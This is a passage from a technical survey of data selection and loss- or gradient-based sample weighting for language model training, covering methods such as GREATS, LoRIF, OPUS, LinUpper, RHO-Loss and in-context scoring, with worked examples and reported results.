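Suppose that one sample has activations $(1, 2)$ and output gradient $(3, -1)$, and another has $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their weight gradients have entries 3, −1, 6, −2 and 2, 2, 1, 1, with an inner product of $6 - 2 + 6 - 2 = 8$. The shortcut multiplies the inner product of the activations by that of the output gradients, which gives the same result, $4 \times 2 = 8$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the shortcut needs about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Adding the results from all the layers gives the full inner product $g(z_1) \cdot g(z_2)$.

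Wang and colleagues call this the ghost inner product. They adapted it from ghost clipping, a technique in differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. The forward pass already computes every sample's activations, and the backward pass computes every sample's output gradients, since each sample's loss depends only on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore put the validation examples in the same batch as the candidates and run one backward pass on the summed losses. Once GREATS has chosen its samples, it computes the gradient for the update from the stored vectors, without a second pass.

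Text complicates this a little, because a sample with $T$ tokens has an activation vector and an output gradient at each position. Its weight gradient is the sum of $T$ multiplication tables, and the inner product of two samples becomes a sum over all pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} (a_{1t} \cdot a_{2t'})(b_{1t} \cdot b_{2t'})$$

This requires two tables of $T \times T$ numbers, which take less memory than the layer's gradient only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. The method also works for LoRA, but the limit is lower because LoRA gradients are small. For a rank-128 matrix attached to 4,096 inputs, it is 512 tokens. For longer samples, Wang and colleagues form the layer's gradients and multiply them directly, which still needs only one backward pass.

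In a speed test that pretrained a small GPT model on OpenWebText, regular training processed 76.2 samples per second and GREATS with the ghost inner product processed 71.3, a slowdown of about 6 percent. GREATS with a separate gradient for each sample processed 4.2. Selecting by gradient norm, also with separate gradients, was faster at 6.8 because it needs no validation gradients.

By these figures, scoring adds little time to a training step, but selection may still not save time overall, because every candidate goes through a forward and a backward pass before the trainer discards half of them. If the 71.3 samples per second include all candidates, the model learned from only about 36 per second. Selection then saves time only if the model learns sufficiently more from the chosen samples than from random ones. The batch must also leave enough GPU memory for the validation examples, or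 the trainer has to process them in additional backward passes.

### Compressing gradients for a whole dataset

The ghost inner product compares samples that are in memory at the same time, so ranking a million samples against a new target set means processing the dataset again. The alternative is to compute each gradient once and store a compressed version.

Random projection is the standard way to compress a gradient. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows, which reduces it to $D$ numbers. With suitable scaling, the inner product of two projected gradients equals the original inner product on average. The typical error is around $1/\sqrt{D}$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths, or about 3 percent of that product for $D = 1{,}024$. An error of this size hardly matters for two gradients with a cosine of 0.8, but it can hide the difference between cosines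 of 0.01 and 0.03.

LESS, a 2024 method by Xia and colleagues, computes gradients only for the LoRA matrices and shrinks them with random projection. It then selects the instruction-tuning samples whose projected gradients are most similar to those of a small target set.

The projection matrix can itself be a problem. To reduce the 16.8 million weight gradients of a single layer to 1,024 numbers, it needs 17 billion entries, more than twice as many as a 7-billion-parameter model has parameters. LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the multiplication-table structure to avoid this. It projects the activations with one small random matrix, $P_{\text{in}}$, and the output gradients with another, $P_{\text{out}}$:

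$$M(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_{\text{out}}^\top b_t)(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t)^\top$$

If each matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 32, the two together have about 262,000 entries. The result $M(z)$ is a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers, and computing it doesn't require forming the full gradient.

*LoRIF* (Low-Rank Influence Functions; Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses this table further. Gradients of linear layers usually have low effective rank, meaning that a sum of a few outer products reproduces most of their content. LoRIF keeps only the best single outer product, $M(z) \approx u v^\top$, and stores the vectors $u$ and $v$, which takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. By the ghost identity, the inner product of two compressed gradients is then $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$.

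Keeping one table loses information, but the space saved allows a larger projection. In tests on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that quadrupling $D$ improved the scores more than keeping four tables instead of one, even though quadrupling $D$ only doubled storage and keeping four tables quadrupled it. The smaller files are also faster to search. With 233,000 training samples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96 percent of that time loading gradients from disk. Storing single tables reduced the total to 11 seconds.

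### The curvature correction

LoRIF and LoGRA also keep a version of the Hessian term from influence functions. They replace the Hessian with a matrix built from the stored gradients. If $G$ has one compressed training gradient per row and $\lambda$ is a small positive number, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') \approx g(z')^\top (G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1} g(z)$$

with the sign arranged so that a positive value means a helpful sample. The inverse gives each direction a weight of $1/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared training gradients along that direction. A direction that most samples share, perhaps one that encodes the format of an answer, therefore counts for little, and a direction that few samples share counts for more. A plain inner product weights all directions equally.

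The matrix has $D \times D$ entries for each layer. If $D$ is 150,000, which Li and colleagues would like to reach even for GPT-2 small, the matrix would take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF stores only the directions with the largest $\sigma$ and gives all the others the weight $1/\lambda$.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by training GPT-2 small on many subsets of a Wikipedia dataset and measuring the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the retrained models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the outputs in exactly the right order.

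| Method | Curvature correction | Rank correlation | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inner product | no | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA | yes | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small files | yes | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large files | yes | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | yes | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

EK-FAC, a 2023 method, uses uncompressed gradients and recomputes them for every batch of queries, which explains both its accuracy and the 20 hours it takes. Compression therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, but leaving out the correction reduces it far more. With the same projection size as LoGRA, the plain inner product had less than a fifth of LoGRA's correlation with the retraining results.

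The gap was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, where repeated retraining would take too much computation. Li and colleagues instead trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked samples and measured how much more probable the target response became. The increase was 0.41 percentage points for plain inner products, 0.55 for LoGRA, and 0.99 for LoRIF with a larger projection. LoRIF used 647 GiB of storage, compared with 1,639 GiB for LoGRA. Plain inner products did better on this test than on retraining, as expected, because they predict the effect of a single step. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model and its 3.8 million fine-tuning samples, where it again beat LoGRA with less storage.

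In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues tested the leave-one-out definition directly. They removed 50 samples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds. In this small setting, the scores predicted the measured effects of single removals moderately well, with correlations of 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

### Scoring a million samples in an hour

LoRIF still needs a forward and a backward pass for every training sample before it can process any query. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) presented SimpleLoRIF, a version that needs less compute. They computed gradient embeddings (their term for the stored vectors) for all 939,343 samples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 33 samples per second per GPU. They used the embeddings to remove samples that resemble unsafe responses,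 which the section "Gradient scores aimed at safe and unsafe responses" covers.

SimpleLoRIF keeps LoRIF's 64 numbers per layer but takes gradients only from the last four transformer blocks. The backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop after those four. A full backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a model with 32 blocks, stopping after four would reduce the total computation per sample from about 3 times that of a forward pass to about 1.25 times. The GPU also has to hold fewer activations, which leaves room for larger batches. If each block has seven linear layers, as in Llama models, each sample is stored as 1,792 numbers, and the whole dataset fits in about 7 gigabytes.

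The other simplification is to drop the curvature correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that they do not need it because they use the scores only to rank samples, not to estimate changes in loss. But the correction weights some directions more than others, so it can change the ranking too. The tests on GPT-2 small used a rank correlation, so their results are a reason for caution about plain inner products even in a method that only ranks. Those results may not carry over directly, since the model was much smaller and a few very long gradients can dominate an inner product unless the method normalises them.

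Reddy and colleagues varied four settings on a mathematics benchmark to reduce SimpleLoRIF's computation while keeping its quality adequate. The size of the projection had little effect on speed or quality, whereas Li and colleagues had found it important for predicting the effects of retraining. Cutting samples short saved time, but Reddy and colleagues considered it risky for longer documents. Using a smaller model to compute the gradients reduced quality too much. Only limiting the number of blocks gave a good balance of speed and quality. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. They report a 91.53 percent speedup with four blocks over the unrestricted version.

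Reddy and colleagues scored each mathematics test question by the cosine between its gradient and that of the most similar training sample. They then tested whether questions the model newly answered correctly after training had higher scores than the others. The AUC was 0.684, which means that a randomly chosen newly solved question scored higher than a randomly chosen question from the rest about 68 percent of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

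This is some evidence that the compressed gradients reflect what the model learns. But the experiment ranks test questions, while a data filter has to rank training samples, and it covers mathematics rather than refusals. Reddy and colleagues chose the last four blocks to save computation, not because those blocks matter most for safety, so the ablation cannot show how well four blocks capture safety-related changes. They also report separate tests on insecure code and attack success rates, which address that question more directly.

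### When the optimiser is Adam

The alignment score assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. A parameter whose past gradients were small therefore moves further for the same new gradient.

This can change the order of the samples, and even the sign of a score. Suppose the target gradient is $(2, 1)$, and Adam's record halves the step for the first parameter and quadruples the step for the second. The table omits the learning rate, which is the same for both samples.

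| Sample | Gradient | Plain score | Gradient after Adam's scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (3, −1) | 5 | (1.5, −4) | −1 |
| F | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 8) | 8 |

The plain score ranks E above F. But under Adam, a step on E would raise the target loss slightly, while a step on F would lower it a lot.

GREATS uses plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation but say it worked well in their experiments. They could not simply put Adam's scaling into the ghost inner product, because each term $a_j b_k$ would then have its own divisor and the double sum would no longer split into two small inner products.

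In *OPUS* (2026), Wang and colleagues score the step that the optimiser would take. For AdamW, they divide the step into two parts. One part comes from momentum (a running average of past gradients) and from weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It is the same whichever candidates the trainer picks, so it cannot affect their order, and OPUS ignores it. The other part is the new gradient after scaling. OPUS treats the scaling factors as fixed at their values from the previous step, although each new gradient would alter them slightly. If $P_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors and $S$ the set of samples already chosen, the score is

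$$\text{score}(z \mid S) = \eta\, \big(P_t\, g(z)\big) \cdot g(v) \;-\; \eta^2\, \big(P_t\, g(z)\big) \cdot \sum_{z^* \in S} P_t\, g(z^*)$$

This is the GREATS score with an identity Hessian, except that the scaled step replaces each training gradient. The target gradient $g(v)$ stays unscaled because it is the slope of the target loss, not a step the optimiser takes.

Since the ghost identity no longer applies, OPUS compresses the scaled gradients with CountSketch, which randomly assigns each gradient entry to one of 8,192 slots, multiplies it by a random sign, and sums the entries in each slot. On average, the inner products of the sketches equal those of the scaled gradients. For the largest weight matrix in GPT-2 XL, the sketch is about 1,250 times smaller than the gradient. Wang and colleagues report 4.7 percent additional computation. They limit this partly by scoring only 512 tokens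 of each sequence, although the model trains on sequences of at least 4,096 tokens.

OPUS also supports Muon, a newer optimiser that transforms each weight matrix's update as a whole instead of rescaling its entries separately. For Muon, $P_t$ is not diagonal, and OPUS approximates the transformation by a fixed linear map.

Wang and colleagues tested OPUS in pretraining. They trained GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, with 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 30 billion tokens of web text, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks (in percent):

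| Model and optimiser | Random selection | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 41.43 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 39.25 | 41.01 |
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.25 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 41.75 |

OPUS came first in all four settings, and GREATS was worse than random selection in three of them. This fits the claim that scores based on raw gradients are misleading when the optimiser is not plain gradient descent. However, OPUS also differs from GREATS in its benchmark-like target and its random draws, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

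Two variants of OPUS for GPT-2 XL with Muon suggest that these other differences matter. Replacing the benchmark-like target with a standard one lowered the average from 41.75 to 41.03. The other variant, which used greedy selection, averaged 40.49, only 0.2 points above random selection, even though it still based its scores on the optimiser's step.

Much of the variation in that setting comes from one benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. OPUS scored 48.08 percent on it and random selection scored 36.54 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 104 questions, in which case the difference would be 12 answers. Without this benchmark, OPUS's lead over random selection shrinks from about 1.5 points to 0.3. The AdamW results do not depend on a single benchmark in this way. For GPT-2 Large, OPUS led random selection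 by 2.1 points, and most of the benchmarks contributed to that lead.

Wang and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base on scientific text. After 0.5 billion tokens, the model trained with OPUS did better on science benchmarks than one trained on 3 billion tokens without selection. This setting is closer to fine-tuning, but the data were still documents, not prompts paired with responses. Fine-tuning runs are often short, and Adam usually starts them without a record of past gradients, so its early scaling factors may be unreliable.

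Errors from the optimiser can also affect rankings computed before training. Reddy and colleagues chose gradients because a sample's gradient describes the model's update from training on it. With Adam this is only approximately true, so a filter based on raw gradients could keep a sample like F and remove one like E when a filter based on the optimiser's actual steps would do the opposite.

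## Weighting a sample by its loss

A gradient score requires a target to compare with and at least part of a backward pass for every candidate. The loss requires no computation beyond the forward pass. But it is a single number with no direction, so it doesn't show whether a response is hard to predict because it teaches something new, contains an error, or is unlike anything the model normally writes.

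Researchers have proposed contradictory rules for weighting samples by their loss. Most favour samples with high or moderate losses, but one method from 2025 favours those with the lowest losses.

### From losses to weights

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, replace the plain average of the gradients in a batch with a weighted one:

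$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i=1}^{b} w_i \, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{b} w_i = 1$$

If every weight is $1/b$, this is ordinary training. In pretraining, a model usually sees each text only once, so the trainer cannot use losses stored from earlier passes, which Loshchilov and Hutter relied on. The weights therefore depend only on the current model's losses on the current batch.

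The trainer first rescales these losses to a fixed range:

$$h_i = \alpha \left( \frac{2(\ell_i - \ell_{\min})}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} - 1 \right)$$

The lowest loss in the batch becomes $-\alpha$ and the highest becomes $\alpha$. In the published code, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\ell_i$ is the average loss per token. The trainer then applies one of three rules:

- **LinUpper:** $s_i = \min(h_i + \alpha,\ \alpha)$. The score rises with the loss up to the middle of the range and then stays flat.
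- **Quadratic:** $s_i = \alpha\,(1 - h_i^2/\alpha^2)$. The score is highest for moderate losses and falls to zero at both ends.
- **Extremes:** $s_i = |h_i|$. The score is highest for the easiest and the hardest samples.

Finally, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/r}}$$

The temperature $r$ controls how much the weights differ. Sow and colleagues start with $r = 100$, which makes the weights almost equal, because losses carry little information while the model is still learning basic patterns. After a warm-up period, they lower $r$ so that the losses affect the weights more.

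Suppose a batch has four samples with losses 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and $\alpha = r = 1$. The losses span a range of 4, so the rescaled losses are −1, −0.5, 0 and 1. LinUpper gives them scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1.649, 2.718 and 2.718, which add up to 8.085, so the first sample gets a weight of $1/8.085 = 0.124$.

| Loss | $h$ | Uniform | LinUpper | Quadratic | Extremes |
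|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.250 | 0.124 | 0.146 | 0.336 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.310 | 0.204 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.124 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.336 | 0.146 | 0.336 |

LinUpper gives the two hardest samples equal weight, while Quadratic gives the hardest sample the same weight as the easiest. With $r = 0.4$, LinUpper would give the easiest sample a weight of 0.035 and each of the two hardest a weight of 0.422.

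The cap in LinUpper is meant to stop outliers from dominating the update, but it protects less than the formula suggests because an outlier widens the range of losses. If the highest loss were 20.5 instead of 4.5, the other three samples would all be near the bottom of the range. The outlier's weight would rise from 0.336 to 0.450, and the weight of the sample with loss 2.5 would drop from 0.336 to 0.202.

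The rescaling also makes every weight relative to the batch. A sample with a loss of 2.5 can get a high weight in one batch and a low weight in another, and the weights do not become more equal as the model improves. This matters more in the small batches common in fine-tuning, where one unusual sample can set the range for all the others.

### The convergence theorem

Sow and colleagues motivate these rules with a bound on how far the average training loss can remain above its minimum. It covers full gradient descent on $M$ samples and rests on three assumptions:

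- Each sample's loss is a convex function of the parameters, so that it has no local minimum other than the global one.
- A single parameter setting $\theta^*$ minimises the loss on every sample at once.
- No weight exceeds $2/M$, twice the uniform weight.

The proof also requires the gradients to change smoothly. Then, if $\bar\theta_T$ is the average of the parameters over $T$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big[\ell(\bar\theta_T; z_i) - \ell(\theta^*; z_i)\big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2}{T}\right) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \delta_t$$

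$$\delta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big(\frac{1}{M} - w_i\Big)\big[\ell(\theta_t; z_i) - \ell(\theta^*; z_i)\big]$$

The first term shrinks as training goes on, whatever the weights. The weights affect the bound through $\delta_t$, which is the plain average of the loss gaps minus their weighted average. With uniform weights, $\delta_t$ is zero. If samples with large gaps get more weight, it is negative and the bound is tighter.

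Suppose every loss in the worked example could fall to zero. The plain average is 2.25 and the LinUpper average is 2.72, so $\delta$ is −0.47. For Extremes $\delta$ is −0.05, and for Quadratic it is +0.06. By this measure, Extremes is slightly better than uniform weighting and Quadratic is slightly worse.

The most negative $\delta_t$ comes from giving weight $2/M$ to the half of the samples with the largest gaps and zero to the rest. Sow and colleagues report that this performs poorly in practice because it discards half the data. They therefore add a penalty of strength $r$ for deviating from uniform weights. The solution is proportional to $\min\{e^{h_i/r},\, 2/M\}$, which they identify with LinUpper. The two have the same shape, but the solution caps the weight itself, whereas LinUpper caps the score at the middle of the batch's range.

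LinUpper therefore does not guarantee that weights stay below $2/M$. In the 7-billion-parameter run, with batches of 128, the largest weight at each step was around 0.01, below the limit of 0.0156. The GPT-2 runs used a lower temperature, $r = 0.4$, and batches of 48. With those settings, one outlier among otherwise easy samples could receive about a fifth of the total weight, nearly five times the limit of $2/48$.

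Language models also violate the first two assumptions. The loss of a network with many layers is not convex, and one model cannot minimise every sample's loss when the data contain different continuations of the same text. If two fine-tuning samples pair the same prompt with different responses, raising the probability of one response eventually lowers the probability of the other.

The paper also gives a version of the bound that does not assume convexity, but in that version the weights multiply squared gradient norms instead of loss gaps. It supports giving more weight to samples with large gradient norms, which LinUpper does not compute. All these results are upper bounds on training loss. A tighter bound does not prove that training is faster, and training loss does not measure performance on new tasks.

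### Results in pretraining

Sow and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on SlimPajama, a public collection of text from seven sources, for 20,000 steps each. They also trained two models with the Llama architecture on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using about 100 billion tokens for the smaller and 175 billion for the larger. The main baseline was uniform weighting. The first three rows of the table give log perplexity, which is the average loss per token on held-out text (lower is better).

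| Model | Measure | Uniform | LinUpper | Quadratic | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | log perplexity | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| GPT-2, 210M | log perplexity | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| GPT-2, 300M | log perplexity | 3.13 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| GPT-2, 300M | accuracy on 4 tests, % | 39.4 | 40.9 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama, 1.4B | accuracy on 19 tests, % | 46.56 | 47.55 | – | – |
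| Llama, 7B | accuracy on 19 tests, % | 49.79 | 51.14 | – | – |

LinUpper has the best result in every row. On the 300-million-parameter model, a 0.03 difference in log perplexity means about 3 percent lower perplexity. Quadratic and Extremes have higher perplexity than uniform weighting, even though the bound in the worked example slightly favoured Extremes.

The gains in perplexity are uneven across sources. For the 300-million-parameter model, LinUpper did better on books, the two web collections and Wikipedia, tied on scientific papers, and did worse on computer code, where log perplexity rose from 1.66 to 1.72. Code had the lowest loss of the seven sources, while books and web text had the highest. LinUpper may therefore work partly by shifting training from predictable sources to less predictable ones. Sow and colleagues attribute the gains to less repetition of redundant data and better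 handling of noisy text.

LinUpper also improved DoGE and DoReMi, two methods that weight whole sources instead of single samples. Average accuracy on the four tests rose from 40.8 to 41.5 percent with DoGE and from 41.0 to 41.5 percent with DoReMi. The paper also compares LinUpper with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case by weighting samples in proportion to the exponential of their loss, with no cap. Its average accuracy ranged from 35.7 to 40.3 percent across five settings, compared with 40.9 percent for LinUpper. The most aggressive setting did worst, which supports limiting the weight of high-loss samples.

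The gain of 1.35 points on the 7-billion-parameter model depends heavily on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model with uniform weights scored 49.9 percent on it, no better than guessing, and the LinUpper model scored 69.4 percent. Without SST-2, the average gain over the other 18 tests is about 0.3 points. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, LinUpper lowered the SST-2 score by 7.5 points, so excluding the test would increase the average gain for that model. These swings suggest that SST-2 is an unstable measure for such models, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs.

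The weights in the 7-billion-parameter run were also close to uniform. The text of the paper gives a temperature of $r = 1$ after the warm-up, but its table of settings lists 0.4 for the GPT-2 models, 1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At $r = 2$, the highest weight in a batch is at most 1.65 times the lowest. In temperature tests on GPT-2, results at $r = 1$ were already close to those of uniform weighting, while $r = 0.2$ could do harm, possibly because it nearly discarded the easy samples.

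### Evidence from fine-tuning

All of these results concern pretraining. Sow and colleagues did no instruction tuning before their tests, so the experiments don't show how LinUpper, Quadratic and Extremes behave when training starts from a finished language model. Such a model already predicts many responses well, and the developer usually wants to keep most of its abilities. Fine-tuning may also use the same data several times, so under a rule that favours high losses, the model has repeated chances to fit the same errors.

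*Take the Bull by the Horns* (2024), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on instruction data and compared several ways of using the loss to select or weight samples. Training only on the samples with the highest losses, or only on those with the lowest, markedly reduced performance, especially on MMLU. The paper's own method, IR-DRO, did better than uniform weighting. Sow and colleagues describe it as focusing on samples with medium losses, which makes it more like Quadratic than LinUpper. The best choice also varied by test. Simple samples helped more on WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about pronouns.

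*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also gives less weight to what the model has mastered, but it measures mastery by whether the model answers correctly instead of by its loss. For each training question, the current model writes two answers, and an automatic checker marks them. The expert solution gets the weight $1 - \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers, so the weight is 0, 0.5 or 1.

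Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 percent on the MATH-500 test before training, 52.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 57.4 percent after fine-tuning with samples weighted by their loss. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2 percent after either kind of fine-tuning. Most of the benefit of weighting on the larger model came from avoiding the drop seen with ordinary fine-tuning, since its final score was only one point higher than before training.

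A sample can have a high loss even when the model's success rate on it is high, because the model may reliably solve the problem using different steps from those in the expert solution. LinUpper would give such a sample a high weight, while the rule of Wen and colleagues would give it almost none. However, the success rate can be measured only on tasks whose answers a program can check, and measuring it requires the model to generate full answers during training.

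### Highest-loss selection and reducible loss

Highest-loss selection, the simplest rule that favours hard samples, updates the model at each step only on the $k$ candidates with the highest losses. If $k$ is half the batch, this rule minimises $\delta_t$ without the penalty, provided the losses rank the samples in the same order as the loss gaps. It can save computation because the discarded samples need no backward pass. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, though, it was hardly better than random selection.

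Samples can rank differently by total loss than by average loss per token. A response of 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 has a total of 100, while a response of 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 has a total of 30. Total loss ranks the long, predictable response above the short, surprising one, and average loss reverses that order. Fine-tuning responses range from one word to several pages, so the choice between total and average loss may affect which samples are selected as much as the selection rule does.

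The more basic difficulty is that some of a sample's loss may be impossible to remove. For example, training on other text won't help a model predict a random string. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by using the gap $\ell(\theta_t; z_i) - \ell(\theta^*; z_i)$. Because $\theta^*$ is unknown, LinUpper and highest-loss selection use the raw loss instead.

RHO-Loss, which Mindermann and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates the removable part with a reference model, a second model trained on a small, trusted holdout set. The score is the current model's loss minus the reference model's:

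$$s(z) = \ell(\theta_t; z) - \ell(\theta_{\mathrm{ho}}; z)$$

Here are the same four losses with invented reference losses:

| Sample | Current loss | Reference loss | RHO-Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Partly learned | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| New and learnable | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Garbled | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

Selecting the sample with the highest loss would pick the garbled one first. RHO-Loss gives the garbled sample the same low score as the sample the model has already learned, and gives a higher score to the new, learnable sample.

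The score also has a derivation, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, restate for fine-tuning. The aim is to find the sample that most lowers the loss on the holdout set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}}$. An ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability, assigns the same joint probability to $z$ and the holdout set whichever it meets first. Write $\ell(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D})$ for the loss of a learner that has trained on $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the data used so far. Taking negative logarithms gives

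$$\ell(z \mid \mathcal{D}_t) + \ell(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}} \mid \mathcal{D}_t, z) = \ell(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}} \mid \mathcal{D}_t) + \ell(z \mid \mathcal{D}_t, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}})$$

and rearranging,

$$\ell(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}} \mid \mathcal{D}_t) - \ell(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}} \mid \mathcal{D}_t, z) = \ell(z \mid \mathcal{D}_t) - \ell(z \mid \mathcal{D}_t, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}})$$

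The left side is how much training on $z$ would lower the holdout loss, and the right side is how much training on the holdout set would lower the loss on $z$. The right side is much easier to compute, because one model trained on the holdout set can score every candidate with forward passes alone.

The gradient alignment score has the same symmetry, because the inner product of two gradients does not depend on their order. If the reference model were the current model after one small step on the holdout set, RHO-Loss would therefore rank samples almost exactly as single-step TracIn does. Although RHO-Loss uses only losses, it belongs with the methods that have a target, and like them it depends on how well that target represents the task.

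The derivation strictly requires a reference model trained on both the holdout set and all the data used so far, which would mean retraining it throughout the run. RHO-Loss trains it once, on the holdout set alone. The reference model is then not updated as the main model trains, so a sample can keep a misleading score even if both models would have low loss on it after training on more data. Fine-tuned language models are also not exact Bayesian learners, so the equality holds only approximately.

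### Putting the holdout set in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues avoid the reference model by using in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They compute the loss on each sample twice, once normally and once with holdout examples placed before it:

$$s_{\mathrm{ICA}}(z) = \ell(y \mid x;\, \theta_t) - \ell(y \mid x,\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ho}};\, \theta_t)$$

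In-context approximation (ICA) gives a sample a high score if putting holdout examples in the prompt makes the sample's response much easier to predict, which suggests that the sample has something in common with the holdout set. The whole holdout set rarely fits in a prompt, so the method uses the three holdout examples most similar to each sample. It then rescales the scores within each batch so that the lowest-scoring sample gets a weight of 0 and the highest a weight of 1.

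The experiments fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The holdout examples for Alpaca came from a cleaned version of the same dataset, and those for a set of Yahoo questions and answers came from a single topic. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and chose the one closer in meaning to the reference answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the response from the model trained with ICA weights, as a range over four models.

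| ICA weights compared with | Alpaca | Yahoo answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | 71–83% | 79–85% |
| RHO-Loss | 49–51% | 47–54% |
| One-shot scoring | 57–62% | 59–67% |

ICA performed about as well as RHO-Loss, but it added about 1.5 percent to the training time of a 3-billion-parameter model, while RHO-Loss added roughly 10 percent. ICA also slightly outperformed LESS and GREATS on the Yahoo data, with win rates just above 50 percent on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

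One-shot scoring reverses ICA by placing the candidate sample in the prompt and measuring the change in loss on other examples. The two methods would agree for an ideal Bayesian learner, so ICA's consistent advantage suggests that in-context learning only loosely approximates training.

The large margins over unweighted training have some caveats. On the Yahoo data, the training set covers many topics and the test set covers one, so any method that finds the right topic should easily outperform unweighted training. On Alpaca, the references share the style of the holdout set, so a judge that rewards closeness to a reference also rewards learning that style. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained and evaluated each model only once.

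The overhead is also low because the method scores every sample only once, before training. Models trained with three, five or nine rounds of scoring won 50.7, 52.8 and 51.6 percent of comparisons against the default single round, so updating the scores made little difference here. Using a hard cut-off instead of weights did worse. Training only on the top quarter of samples won 48.7 percent of comparisons against weighting, and training on the top half or the top tenth won about 40 percent.

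Similarity between the prompt examples and the sample could also inflate the score. The method retrieves the holdout examples closest to the sample, and a language model can copy phrases from its prompt. A sample that shares wording with a holdout example may therefore score highly even if training on it would help little with the rest of the holdout set.

### Favouring samples the model already finds easy

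In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite of what Sow and colleagues advise. They want to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. Developers often cannot counter it by mixing in old training data, because the data used to train many public models are unavailable.

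The method, called FLOW, computes each sample's loss under the original model, before any fine-tuning. It then sets

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(\theta_0; z_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

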